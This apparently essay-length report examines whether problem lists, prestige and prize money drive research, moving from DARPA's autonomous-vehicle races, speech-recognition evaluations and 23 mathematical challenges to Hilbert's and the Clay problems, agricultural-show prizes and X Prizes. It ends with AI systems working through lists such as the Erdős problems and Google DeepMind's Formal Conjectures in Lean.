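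California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, after three of its cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 and a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles. The problem had persisted despite an earlier restriction and corrections made after similar incidents in May, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The order applied only to California, but Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere and kept operating on city streets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared video of one car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. DARPA's 2007 qualifying course included construction areas, but cars only had to steer round them, and no road workers were present.

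The races were less successful in their military purpose. Congress had wanted a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, and the military fell far short of that. But TerraMax's manufacturer did transfer technology from the 2005 race to an unmanned cargo truck, which it demonstrated within four months.

### Later contests

DARPA has since used the same approach for robots and for computer security.

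| Final | Task | Finalists | Result | First prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics Challenge, June 2015 | Eight disaster-response tasks within an hour | 23 | Three teams completed all eight, the fastest in 44 min 28 s | $2 million |
| Cyber Grand Challenge, August 2016 | Find, exploit and repair flaws in unfamiliar programs without human help | 7 | A system called Mayhem scored the most points | $2 million |
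| AI Cyber Challenge, August 2025 | Find and repair flaws planted in real open-source software | 7 | The finalists together found 54 of 70 and repaired 43 | $4 million |

The Robotics Challenge followed the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, where radiation kept people away from valves they needed to open. Robots had to drive a car, open a door, turn a valve and climb stairs while their operators worked over a poor radio link. DARPA made the final harder after teams did well in the December 2013 trials. The winning robot, from the South Korean university KAIST, could kneel and roll on wheels at its knees. This was a clever way to cross the course's long stretches of flat floor, but it would be less useful in a collapsed building.

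The Cyber Grand Challenge ran on a simplified operating system with seven basic commands, while an ordinary one has hundreds. Mayhem then entered a contest against human teams at the same conference and finished last. The AI Cyber Challenge came much closer to its purpose, because the competitors worked on software that people use. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. But the organisers had to invent most of the flaws to score the answers, and invented flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

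### A shared score without a prize

DARPA had an older way of steering engineers, which it developed for speech recognition. In 1971 the agency, then called ARPA, began a five-year programme to build systems that understood connected speech with a vocabulary of about a thousand words. Carnegie Mellon's system Harpy met the target in 1976. But each group had chosen its own subject matter and limits on what a speaker could say, so nobody could fairly compare the systems. Harpy's grammar allowed relatively few words at each point in a sentence, which made its task easier.

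When DARPA returned to the subject in the mid-1980s, it gave every group the same recordings. A typical evaluation had four steps:

1. DARPA distributed recordings with correct transcripts, which the groups used to develop their systems.
2. The National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, released new recordings without transcripts.
3. Each group sent back what its system had recognised, and the bureau scored all the answers with the same program.
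4. The groups met to compare scores and explain their methods.

The usual score is the word error rate:

(S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system replaced with a different word, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. If someone says "do not open the valve" and the system writes "do open the valve", it has left out one word in five, so the error rate is 20 per cent.

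DARPA offered no prize, but it funded many of the groups through research contracts, and a manager could easily see which ones were falling behind. Some groups joined without DARPA's money, including ones at Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI, so the data and the comparison were evidently enough to attract them. The method also changed how researchers built their systems. They had disagreed about whether to write rules based on phonetics experts' knowledge or to estimate statistical models from recordings. The statistical systems scored better, and most of the field adopted them within a few years.

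When a speech recognition task became too easy, DARPA replaced it with a harder one, moving from sentences read aloud to news broadcasts and telephone conversations. In 1995 an IBM system had an error rate of about 43 per cent on a standard collection of telephone calls. In 2016 Microsoft reported 5.9 per cent on calls from the same collection, which matched the error rate of professional transcribers.

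The score has the same weakness as a race course. Leaving out "not" in the sentence about the valve reverses its meaning, but affects the score no more than leaving out "the". A group that cares only about its score has no reason to treat the two mistakes differently. However, an organiser has more chances to correct this in a repeated evaluation than in a single race, because they can change the data or the scoring each year.

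### Twenty-three mathematical challenges

DARPA also tried a list like Hilbert's. In August 2007 Benjamin Mann, a mathematician and programme manager at DARPA, presented 23 mathematical challenges at the agency's conference (Modha, 2007, *Dr. Benjamin Mann's 23 Mathematical Challenges*). DARPA opened a call for proposals on 7 September, with a deadline a year later (DARPA, 2007). Government Executive's *Contracting for Mathematical Genius* (2008) reported on a solicitation in September 2008 with the goal of "dramatically revolutionizing mathematics".

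The first entry called for a mathematical theory of the brain that is "predictive rather than merely biologically inspired". The third was to "capture and harness stochasticity in nature" (stochasticity means randomness). Another sought an information theory for the evolution of viruses. The last asked for the fundamental laws of biology. Mann credited this question to DARPA's director, Tony Tether, and expected it to remain central for a hundred years. The Japanese blogger potasiumch (2007), in *DARPAチャレンジに脳科学*, wondered what anyone could write in a proposal for it.

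Only three of DARPA's 23 mathematical challenges were well posed: the Riemann hypothesis, the Hodge conjecture and the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which says that any smooth space matching the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. Mathematicians had formulated all three long before, and the first two were already on the Clay Institute's list. The other twenty were research programmes or questions too loose to have a definite answer. Some were no vaguer than Hilbert's request for axioms of physics, but a much larger share of Hilbert's problems were definite.

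The procedure suited the definite entries badly. In a race DARPA paid for a result, but here it had to choose proposals before anyone had solved anything. A commenter on the blog post *Challenges for the Future* (2007) called the list "abysmal" and thought it silly to request proposals for a breakthrough on the Riemann hypothesis. The criticism is fair, since a mathematician who knew how to prove the hypothesis would have little need for a grant, and one who didn't could promise very little. A grant makes more sense for the vague entries, because DARPA could judge whether proposed work was worthwhile even if the work would never complete the entry.

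A description reprinted by Science and Technology News (2012) mentions individual researchers and small teams working on the programme's challenges, but DARPA does not seem to have published an account of what they achieved. DARPA worked on the brain separately through a hardware programme, SyNAPSE. KDnuggets (2008) gives that programme's goal as a chip that matched the function, size and power consumption of a cat's cortex. That goal is much easier to test than a theory of the brain.

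Two of the three well-posed entries now have answers. The Riemann hypothesis has been proved, and an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, in papers dated 4 December 2026. The Hodge conjecture is still open.

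## What moved researchers: the statement, the prestige or the money

Hilbert listed the Riemann hypothesis in 1900, the Clay Institute in 2000 and DARPA in 2007, and Levent Alpöge proved it in 2026. This does not show that any of the lists contributed to the proof, because we cannot observe what would have happened without them.

Historians and economists have to infer what moved researchers from indirect evidence, such as whether a solver had started before the list appeared, or how listed problems compare with similar unlisted ones. The best evidence comes from an organiser who varies the prizes from year to year for reasons unrelated to the state of research, which shows whether people's work follows the prizes. No mathematical list has worked that way, but a Victorian agricultural society's prizes did.

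### Hilbert's list and its author

Hilbert offered no money, so any influence his list had came from the questions themselves or from prestige. Few people at the congress treated his lecture as a turning point. He gave it in the section on bibliography and history, not as a plenary address. Charlotte Angas Scott, who reported on the congress for American mathematicians, described what followed as "a rather desultory discussion". It consisted of Giuseppe Peano's remark that his colleagues had essentially solved the second problem already and a point from Rudolf Mehmke about numerical methods.

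Grattan-Guinness found that Hilbert did not mention the lecture when he wrote to Hurwitz about the congress two weeks later. A Swiss journal printed a summary of the lecture but gave it only five lines in its five-page report on the congress, and the reviewer for the main German abstracting journal left out three of the 23 problems. But the American Mathematical Monthly reported that the lecture was well received, and the congress printed the full text alongside the plenary lectures.

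Henri Poincaré, the other leading mathematician of the day, did not mention Hilbert's problems in his 1908 survey of the future of mathematics. He and Paul Koebe had each proved the main case of the twenty-second problem in 1907, but the problem was to complete a theorem Poincaré had published in 1883, so he had little need for Hilbert to point it out.

The list also left out a great deal. Grattan-Guinness notes that Hilbert set no problem in numerical mathematics, though the field has many definite ones, and largely missed the work of the Italian geometers, whose language he read badly. Hilbert included nothing on matrix theory or mathematical statistics, which is easier to excuse because few mathematicians worked on them in 1900. He also left out what became functional analysis, which treats whole functions as points in a space, although he worked intensively on closely related questions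 from 1903.

All these subjects grew enormously in the twentieth century, although Hilbert had omitted them. Their growth is evidence against the claim by Arthur Jaffe, the Clay Institute's first president, in Harvard Magazine's *Stubborn Theorems* that the work on Hilbert's problems "determined the course of twentieth-century mathematics". Grattan-Guinness suspects that the glamour of the list distorted priorities somewhat, but he does not name a subject that was neglected as a result.

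Hilbert discussed two famous problems, the three-body problem and Fermat's Last Theorem, in his preamble but did not list them. Both attracted strong mathematicians anyway. By 1912 Karl Sundman had solved the three-body problem in a formal sense, with an infinite series that converges far too slowly to be useful, and Andrew Wiles eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem. But Hilbert had praised both problems in the same lecture, so they are not a clean test of what happens without his attention.

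Hilbert's list had its most visible early effect on his own students. Max Dehn solved the third problem, Georg Hamel wrote his 1901 thesis on the fourth, and Erich Hecke's 1910 thesis grew out of the twelfth. But a professor can suggest topics to students without publishing them, so these cases are better evidence of Hilbert's authority than of the list's influence.

The tenth problem is much better evidence. Before Hilbert, number theorists studied particular kinds of equation and had little reason to ask for one procedure that covered them all. In 1944 the American logician Emil Post wrote that the problem "begs for an unsolvability proof", and his student Martin Davis spent years looking for one. Neither had studied with Hilbert. Julia Robinson, whose work was just as important, came to the problem instead through Alfred Tarski's question of whether a polynomial equation can describe the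 powers of two.

Hilbert's former student Otto Blumenthal later judged that few of the problems arose from the general state of mathematics or from other people's research. That makes the list's influence easier to detect, because later work on a question nobody else was asking probably goes back to Hilbert. We can't infer this for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians were already studying. Citation counts wouldn't show whether the list prompted their work either, because a mathematician already working on the hypothesis has good reason to mention that Hilbert listed it.

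The prestige of solving one of Hilbert's problems grew over time. Hermann Weyl, another of Hilbert's students, wrote in 1944 that anyone who solved one joined the "honours class" of mathematicians. By then several well-known people had done so, which made the remaining problems more attractive. A young mathematician in 1950 could expect a solution to bring recognition even from colleagues who knew nothing about the subject. The list therefore probably drew some people to a few problems they would otherwise have ignored, but there is little sign that it set the direction of mathematics as a whole.

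### Where the seven million dollars came from

Jaffe's *The Millennium Grand Challenge in Mathematics* traces the Clay prizes to a paragraph headed "Prize 2000" in a fax he sent in June 1998 to Landon Clay, the Boston businessman who paid for the institute. By November the plan was to publish fifty problems in a book, pay the author of each write-up $1,000, and choose at most twelve problems for special treatment. Wiles talked Jaffe out of an open call for fifty problems, arguing that powerful mathematicians whose suggestions were rejected might try to undermine the project.

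Jaffe always intended to offer some money, but not a fixed sum. The institute would add to a fund every year, and whoever solved a problem would receive the fund divided by the number of problems still open. The problems that took longest to solve would therefore have earned the most. If the institute had added $200,000 a year and the fund had earned no interest, the first solution would have earned about $57,000 after two years or $1.1 million after forty.

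In the spring of 2000 the publisher Faber & Faber offered $1 million for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, to promote a novel about a man obsessed with it. The two-year deadline was so unrealistic that Faber could insure the risk with Lloyd's. Jaffe worried that journalists would remember Faber's million and overlook a fund that started small. He therefore proposed a fixed $7 million in April, and the scientific board approved it on the 10th, six weeks before the announcement in Paris. He thought the offer fairly safe because the problems were so hard that few were likely to be solved soon.

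The size of the prize therefore came from a competition for headlines. Nobody had estimated how much money it would take to make a mathematician change subject. Jaffe says the challenge as a whole was meant to focus attention on hard and important questions, show the public that mathematics is still alive, and inspire students. The Clay Mathematics Institute gave a similar account in December 2026, adding that it wanted to recognise historic achievements. Neither account lists faster solutions as an aim.

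Attaching money also limited the list. In *Clay Mathematics Institute $1,000,000 Prize problems*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Shipman (2000) found Hilbert's selection much more wide-ranging than Clay's but thought it understandable that an organisation paying for solutions would keep its list short.

The prizes were an immediate publicity success. Le Monde put the story on its front page, and several hundred American newspapers ran an Associated Press report. So many people tried to read the problems online that the institute's website became unreachable. The American Mathematical Society took over the traffic, which nearly brought down its own site. Journalists still lead with the money, as Chivers (2026) did in *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem*.

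### Did the million change what mathematicians worked on?

The Millennium prizes certainly changed what amateurs did. In less than a year the institute received more than six hundred letters, emails and manuscripts from people who thought they could solve one of the problems, or sometimes all seven. David Goss, an editor of the Journal of Number Theory, complained that at times he was getting almost more "crank stuff" than legitimate work. Something similar had happened in 1908, after Paul Wolfskehl left 100,000 marks for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The academy in Göttingen received 621 attempts in the first year. Both prizes drew hundreds of people who had no realistic chance of winning, and somebody had to answer them. Jaffe says the flood of amateur papers later subsided.

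The effect on professionals is disputed. Jaffe claimed in 2006 that the challenge had a "profound impact" on research mathematicians and had greatly increased the number of papers, courses and conferences about fundamental questions. He admitted that cause and effect are hard to measure, gave no counts, and was judging a project he had started.

Anatoly Vershik disagreed almost completely in *What Is Good for Mathematics* (2007). He worked at the St Petersburg branch of the Steklov Institute, where Perelman had also been employed. He said, also without giving counts, that the prize had brought no additional people to the Poincaré conjecture and probably none to the other six problems. In his view, a serious mathematician takes up such a problem only after years in the field, and anyone already working on it needs no further encouragement.

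Around 2000, Vershik asked Jaffe what the prizes were for. Jaffe replied that Vershik did not understand the American way of life. Parents who heard that mathematics could earn a million dollars would stop pushing their children towards medicine or law, he said, and rich people would be more willing to fund the subject. Jaffe was the prizes' chief defender, yet even he was thinking mainly of people outside research. Vershik also doubted that the prizes would draw young people to mathematics. He thought that a teenager fascinated by the subject needs no prize, and that one who mainly wants a comfortable life will not be persuaded by a reward for something nearly impossible. He also complained that the press cared less about the Poincaré conjecture than about why anyone would turn down a million dollars.

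Perelman's case supports Vershik. Perelman had been thinking about Hamilton's equation since the mid-1990s, years before the prize existed, and he noted in his first preprint that he had lived partly on savings from earlier jobs in the United States. When he refused the million-dollar prize in 2010, he said that Hamilton deserved as much credit as he did. His refusal does not prove what first motivated him, but the dates make it very unlikely that the money led him to the problem. The Clay Institute later used the money to fund a position for young mathematicians in Paris.

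The prize attracted little work on the Riemann hypothesis. *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, May 2026) reported that hardly anyone in the field was working on it. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said he had no good idea how to start. A few people were trying, since Alessandro Masullo was probably well into his 940-page attempt by then, but the prospect of a million dollars and enormous fame had not persuaded most experts to try.

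A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a mathematician thinks that ten years of work would have one chance in a thousand of producing a proof. The prize is then worth

$1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = $1,000

or $100 a year. Fame would be worth more than the money to most mathematicians, as Jaffe himself said, but it shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, ten years without publications could end a career. Six months after Howlett's article, Alpöge had a proof. The prize had stayed the same, while AI had made success much more likely.

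The prize money cannot explain OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, because the work cost more than the prize and the company does not intend to claim it. But the Millennium list probably influenced the company. OpenAI chose a problem whose solution would make news around the world, and it gave its agents the four alternatives from the official problem description.

Mathematicians also made major advances on problems that the Clay Institute had left out. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes differ by less than 70 million, the first finite bound of this kind. The result bears on the twin prime conjecture, which is on Hilbert's list but not the institute's. Over the same years, mathematicians made little progress on several of the Clay problems. These are too few cases to establish much, but there is no sign in them that the money sped up progress.

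### Medals and money at the agricultural shows

The Royal Agricultural Society of England tested new farm machinery at its annual show, where its engineers measured, for example, how hard horses had to pull a plough. The society announced a year in advance which kinds of machine would compete for prizes and what money or medals it would award. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011) collected data on 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from 1839 to 1939. They sorted the machines into twelve categories and compared the announced prizes with the number of entries and British patents in each.

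Such a comparison can easily mislead, because a society may offer prizes where inventors are already making rapid progress. But from 1856 to 1872 the society followed a fixed rotation. It tested machines for tillage and drainage one year, machines for cultivating and harvesting crops the next, and machines for preparing crops for market and making animal feed in the third. The rotation period is close to an experiment because the society had set the order in 1855, so a prize in a given year was not a response to recent inventions.

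Brunt and colleagues estimated an equation of the form

expected entries = exp(γ₁ × log(prize money) + γ₂ × medals + controls)

for each category and year. The prizes are those announced the year before. The controls allow for lasting differences between categories, for events that affected all of them in the same year, and for gradual trends. An estimate of γ₂ = 0.115, for example, means that one more medal multiplies the expected number of entries by e^0.115, or about 1.12. They used a similar equation for patents.

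| Change in announced prizes | Entries, 1839–1939 | Entries, 1856–72 | Patents, 1856–72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much prize money | 7% more | 12% more | Less than 1% more |
| One more medal of any kind | 12% more | No detectable change | 8% more |
| One more gold medal | 53% more | 144% more | 12 to 16% more |

Doubling the number of money prizes while keeping their average value the same brought in about 23 per cent more entries, but raising the average value did not increase entries. Brunt and colleagues conclude that inventors mainly wanted the society's endorsement, which they could use in advertising. This fits the size of the prizes, since the average money prize was worth only about a third of the price of one machine, and in 1848 manufacturers complained that even the winners did not recover their expenses.

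The society protected the value of its approval by withholding awards when no entry deserved them. In 1877 it offered a gold medal for a machine that could bind sheaves of corn, but the judges thought none of the entries good enough. Cyrus McCormick's machine was among those they rejected, and an improved version won the medal the following year.

The finding about gold medals is striking but fragile, because the society announced only sixteen in the whole century and the estimates for 1856 to 1872 depend on very few of them. In some versions of the calculation, the medals' effect on entries disappears after controlling for prize money in the same categories. Brunt and colleagues also found a detectable effect on patents only during the rotation, not over the full century. They acknowledge that inventors may have held back a patent until their category's turn came, or patented a machine because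 they were about to show it to competitors.

Economists worry that such prizes may only move inventors from one subject to another. Brunt and colleagues concluded in their 2011 working paper that this shift could not explain the increase in invention, but the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), allows that it explains part of the increase. Such a shift would disappoint a government that wants more invention overall, but it is the purpose of publishing a problem list.

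In *Prizes, Publicity and Patents*, Moser and Nicholas (2013) studied the medals that juries awarded to the best exhibits at the Great Exhibition of 1851 in London's Crystal Palace. Nobody had promised these medals for a particular result. Moser and Nicholas compared American patents in the winning technologies with patents in the technologies of other exhibits. After 1851, patenting rose 40 per cent more in the winning technologies. If the others had gone from 10 patents a year to 15, for instance, the winning technologies would have gone from 10 to 21.

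The juries may have recognised technologies that were already about to succeed. Moser and Nicholas checked that the winners had not been growing faster before 1851, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Their comparison with technologies described on the front page of Scientific American suggests that publicity was an important part of the effect. Inventors apparently learned from the medals which fields were promising, and a problem list can convey the same information without a prize.

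Prizes work less well when a solver can earn more elsewhere. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand prizes that the Royal Society of Arts offered between 1750 and 1850, found that inventors usually patented commercially valuable work and ignored the prizes. The society at first refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors had to choose between a prize and a patent. Mathematicians do not face this choice, because nobody can patent a theorem.

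### Spacecraft, cars and the desert races

Modern prizes are much larger, but entrants often spend far more than they can win. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for the first privately built spacecraft to carry people to the edge of space twice within two weeks. Challenge Works (2026), a British organisation that designs prizes, summarises Luciano Kay's study of the competition. Twenty-six teams spent more than $100 million in total, or about $3.8 million each on average. If every team had been equally likely to win, each one's expected winnings would have been about $0.38 million. The winning team spent about $25 million, most of it from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen.

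Unless the teams were wildly optimistic, they must have wanted something besides the cash. Kay found that publicity, credibility and the prospect of later business often mattered more to them. The cash still mattered, because a $10 million prize attracted the worldwide attention that made winning valuable. According to Kay, the Ansari prize sped up work already under way, whereas a $2 million NASA-sponsored contest for lunar landers started work in a narrow field where nobody had been active.

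DARPA's races show a similar pattern. According to press accounts, Carnegie Mellon's team spent roughly $3 million on its 2004 vehicle, three times the prize. Volkswagen, a venture capital firm and a drinks company helped sponsor Stanford's 2005 car, and university staff and students worked many unpaid hours. The sponsors were paying for a place in a famous race and would have been much harder to recruit for an ordinary research project.

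DARPA evidently thought that some contests needed more than a prize at the end. It gave eleven teams up to $1 million each in advance for the 2007 Urban Challenge, and it gave each of the seven Cyber Grand Challenge finalists $750,000 before the final. These contests were partly ordinary research funding, so their results cannot be credited to the prizes alone.

Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012), in *Grand Innovation Prizes*, studied the Automotive X Prize, which offered $10 million for cars that could travel 100 miles on a gallon of petrol or the equivalent in electricity. They observed the contest, interviewed and surveyed people involved in it, and compared their findings with economic theory and with the advice given to governments. The contest differed from both in three ways. Specifying the target was more complicated than theorists assume, the incentives were different (particularly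 the role of patents), and running the contest fairly raised difficulties that the literature had largely ignored.

Three teams shared the prize in 2010, but none of their cars went into mass production. Peter Diamandis, founder of the X Prize Foundation, said in Scientific American's *Automotive X PRIZE winners take a victory lap through New York City* that the size of the purse was meant to give the contest credentials and some initial motivation. Jaffe reasoned similarly about the Clay prizes. Murray and colleagues could describe how the contest worked, but they had no comparable group of engineers without a prize, so they could not show which cars somebody would have built anyway.

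Evidence on modern prizes is generally thin. Challenge Works, which has run more than a hundred of them and has an interest in showing that they work, concedes that few studies convincingly compare the results with what would have happened otherwise. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, also found little quantitative evidence, although the total value of large prizes has grown exponentially since 1970. A report for the IBM Center for The Business of Government draws lessons from the Ansari prize, the lunar lander contest and DARPA's races because they are widely regarded as successes, so it can't be used to estimate how often contests fail, though it is useful for learning how to run one.

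Researchers have randomised smaller contests. Challenge Works describes a trial by Joshua Graff Zivin and Elizabeth Lyons in which participants designed software to help small clinics in Mexico share medical equipment. Some competed for a single prize of $15,000, and others for the same total divided among several winners. The two groups submitted about the same number of designs, of similar average quality, but the single prize produced more novel ones. Money can therefore affect how much risk people take, at least once they have decided to enter.

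### A tally

The table compares the likely influence of the question, prestige and money in the main cases. "Question" means that the published problem statement gave people something to work on that they might otherwise have missed.

| Case | Question | Prestige | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert's tenth problem | Strong | Likely | None offered |
| Weil conjectures | Strong, on Grothendieck's own account | Likely | None offered |
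| Poincaré conjecture | Already famous | Little sign in Perelman's case | None: he had started before the prize |
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | Strong: agents used the official alternatives | Likely | None: the work cost more than the prize |
| Riemann hypothesis | Already famous | Did not attract many experts | No sign of any effect |
| Agricultural shows | Likely | Strong, but from few gold medals | Some effect on entries, little on patents |
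| Ansari X Prize | Likely | Strong | Mostly by attracting attention |
| DARPA's 2004 race | Strong | Strong | Likely, with sponsors paying much of the cost |

There is no evidence that money brought the solver to the problem in any of the five mathematical cases. Money probably helped in the three engineering cases, though much of its effect came through publicity. The cases are not a random sample, and a mathematician who wanted the million-dollar prize might not say so. Still, the difference between mathematics and engineering is what one would expect given their costs.

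Until recently, a mathematician mainly needed time, which a university salary already paid for. A team that wants to race a driverless vehicle has to pay for the vehicle, its sensors and months of testing. A prize gives such a team something to show sponsors, even if the money covers only part of the cost. Mathematics may become more like engineering in this respect if solving a famous problem takes millions of dollars' worth of computing, but a prize would then have to be larger than the Clay Institute's to cover the cost.

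Money is also more useful when a date matters. DARPA needed many teams to bring working vehicles to the same place on the same morning, and a prize open only to teams that did so gave them a reason to be ready. Setting a deadline for a proof is not useful, as Faber's offer for Goldbach's conjecture showed.

The chance of success also matters. Inventors at the agricultural shows could adapt a reaper or plough within a year, so even a modest reward was worth pursuing. Before 2026, the odds of settling the Riemann hypothesis were so poor that doubling the prize would have made little difference. If an organiser can break such a problem into parts that experts have a reasonable chance of solving, that will probably attract more of them than a larger prize for the whole.

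Money can make up for a lack of reputation. Hilbert was one of the most respected mathematicians in the world when he published his list, and people read it because it was his. The Clay Institute was twenty months old in May 2000, and few people outside mathematics had heard of it. Its board included very distinguished mathematicians, but the seven million dollars put their list on the front page.

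## Problem lists given to AI systems

A mathematician can work seriously on only a few problems in a lifetime, so whoever writes a list has to persuade people to choose one of its problems. An AI system doesn't need persuading, and its operator can have it try thousands of entries, including obscure ones that offer neither money nor fame. A listed problem is therefore much more likely to be attempted now. But AI systems can also produce proofs faster than experts can read them, and they may answer a question exactly as written when a specialist would have realised that its author meant something else.

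### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI estimated that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use.

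The figure of 4,000 is useful because companies usually announce successes without mentioning failures. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had put the cost of finding its solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent money on and failed to solve. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Tom Adamczewski of the research group Epoch AI and the mathematician Thomas Bloom make the same complaint about AI mathematics in general, calling the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator".

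OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two. One of the three concerned a special case of the Hodge conjecture. None of them came with Lean code, and OpenAI had warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026).

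Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it is a poor measure of how many errors remain, because experts have not yet read most of the papers closely. One commentator, quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), found most or all of them hard even for experts to read.

About 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Kevin Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Buzzard had the impression that the company published before finishing some of the formalisations.

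Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, whose report Torres summarises, contrasts OpenAI's single prompts with the months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude that led to Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Trying every problem on a list once is a good way to find those that are easier than people thought, but it doesn't reliably show which are really hard, because a problem that isn't solved with one prompt may still be solved through months of guided work.

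### The Erdős problems website

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed a very large number of problems and offered cash prizes for some of them. Bloom, who works at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website. Each entry states a problem in ordinary mathematical language and describes what people have proved about it. Visitors discuss the problem in a comment thread, and Bloom marks it as open or solved. Quanta Magazine reports that Erdős sometimes stated his problems ambiguously, and that Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. Bloom hoped that modern methods would solve the more obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems".

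From the beginning of 2024 to August 2025, the site moved 111 problems from open to solved, though mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier. AI tools then helped move about a hundred more within months, often by finding a forgotten solution in an old paper. Researchers who ran one AI system on the open entries reported 13 results, nine of which were already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques.

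Others were famous, including one that Erdős posed in 1946. He asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom regard this and two other AI solutions as a watershed because mathematicians had written many papers on each of the three problems.

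In August 2026 the site still listed 652 open problems. Bloom chose the most interesting and difficult of them for a test of AI systems, which contains 68 conjectures. For each conjecture, a system has one attempt and a budget of $300 to prove either it or its negation in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and four other models settled none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, with varying budgets. It settled three more conjectures, bringing the total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. Astra succeeded on one conjecture in all six attempts, but on two others in only one attempt out of three, so a single failure is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem.

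One of the five is a question from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, and the ratio N / 2ⁿ, where N is the set's largest member. The powers of two have distinct subset sums, and for {1, 2, 4, 8} the ratio is 8/16 = 0.5. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also has distinct subset sums, with a lower ratio of 7/16 ≈ 0.44. The best previous construction had reached about 0.22. Erdős conjectured that the ratio cannot get arbitrarily close to zero, but Astra proved that it can.

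Astra's 3 per cent success rate on this test is lower than the 9 per cent implied by OpenAI's release, but the two are hard to compare. Bloom had deliberately picked hard problems, and the test required a complete formal proof, whereas OpenAI also counted partial progress.

### Formal Conjectures

Google DeepMind's collection Formal Conjectures gives AI systems problems already written in Lean. The collection contains 7,559 statements, according to the paper describing it, *Formal Conjectures* (2026). Of these, 1,642 are open conjectures and 2,923 are results already proved on paper. The rest are mostly small tests of the definitions. Nearly half of the statements come from Erdős's problems.

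An entry consists of an informal statement, the same statement in Lean, and a placeholder where the proof should go. A solver replaces the placeholder, and Lean checks the result. This works well for yes-or-no questions. If the question is "What is the smallest n with property P?", a solver could reply "the smallest n with property P" and prove this correct without learning anything. Lean cannot check whether an answer is informative, so a person or another AI system has to judge that.

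Adamczewski and Bloom avoided the difficulty in one case by rewriting the question. Mathematicians want to know how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. They know the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the test contains a separate conjecture for each number.

To catch misformalisations, a person with relevant expertise reviews each statement before publication, and automated provers then regularly try to prove and disprove it. If a prover succeeds surprisingly easily, the formalisation is usually wrong. By autumn 2026 the collection's organisers had corrected 291 misformalisations.

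| What went wrong | Example | Number corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Lean read the formula differently from its author | A misplaced bracket changed what the limit applied to | 9 |
| Lean's definitions have unexpected consequences | A definition required all coefficients of a polynomial to be odd, including the zeros beyond its highest power | 103 |
| The author mistranslated the text | A missing condition made the statement easy to disprove | 140 |
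| The text relied on an unstated convention | A question about large numbers did not say that they had to be large | 23 |
| The text had changed as people repeated it | "At most" a certain size became "exactly" that size | 15 |
| The original question was flawed | Erdős's problem 728 | 1 |

The unstated convention belongs to a question from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. The question is whether, for any two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N with at least N^0.49 members each, some member of the first plus some member of the second must be composite (a product of smaller whole numbers). If N = 1, both sets can only be {1}, and the only sum, 1 + 1 = 2, is prime. The Lean version covered every N, so this example disproved it. The corrected version applies only when N is sufficiently large.

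About 87 per cent of the corrected errors arose in translation, and the rest were already in the original text. The organisers audited a sample of 100 entries, mostly solved problems and tests, and found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Most of these were as hard as the intended question or impossible to prove, and only three were weaker than the intended claim. An organiser should therefore expect some wrong entries even after careful review. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that translating everything as quickly as possible would at best waste resources and more probably do lasting damage.

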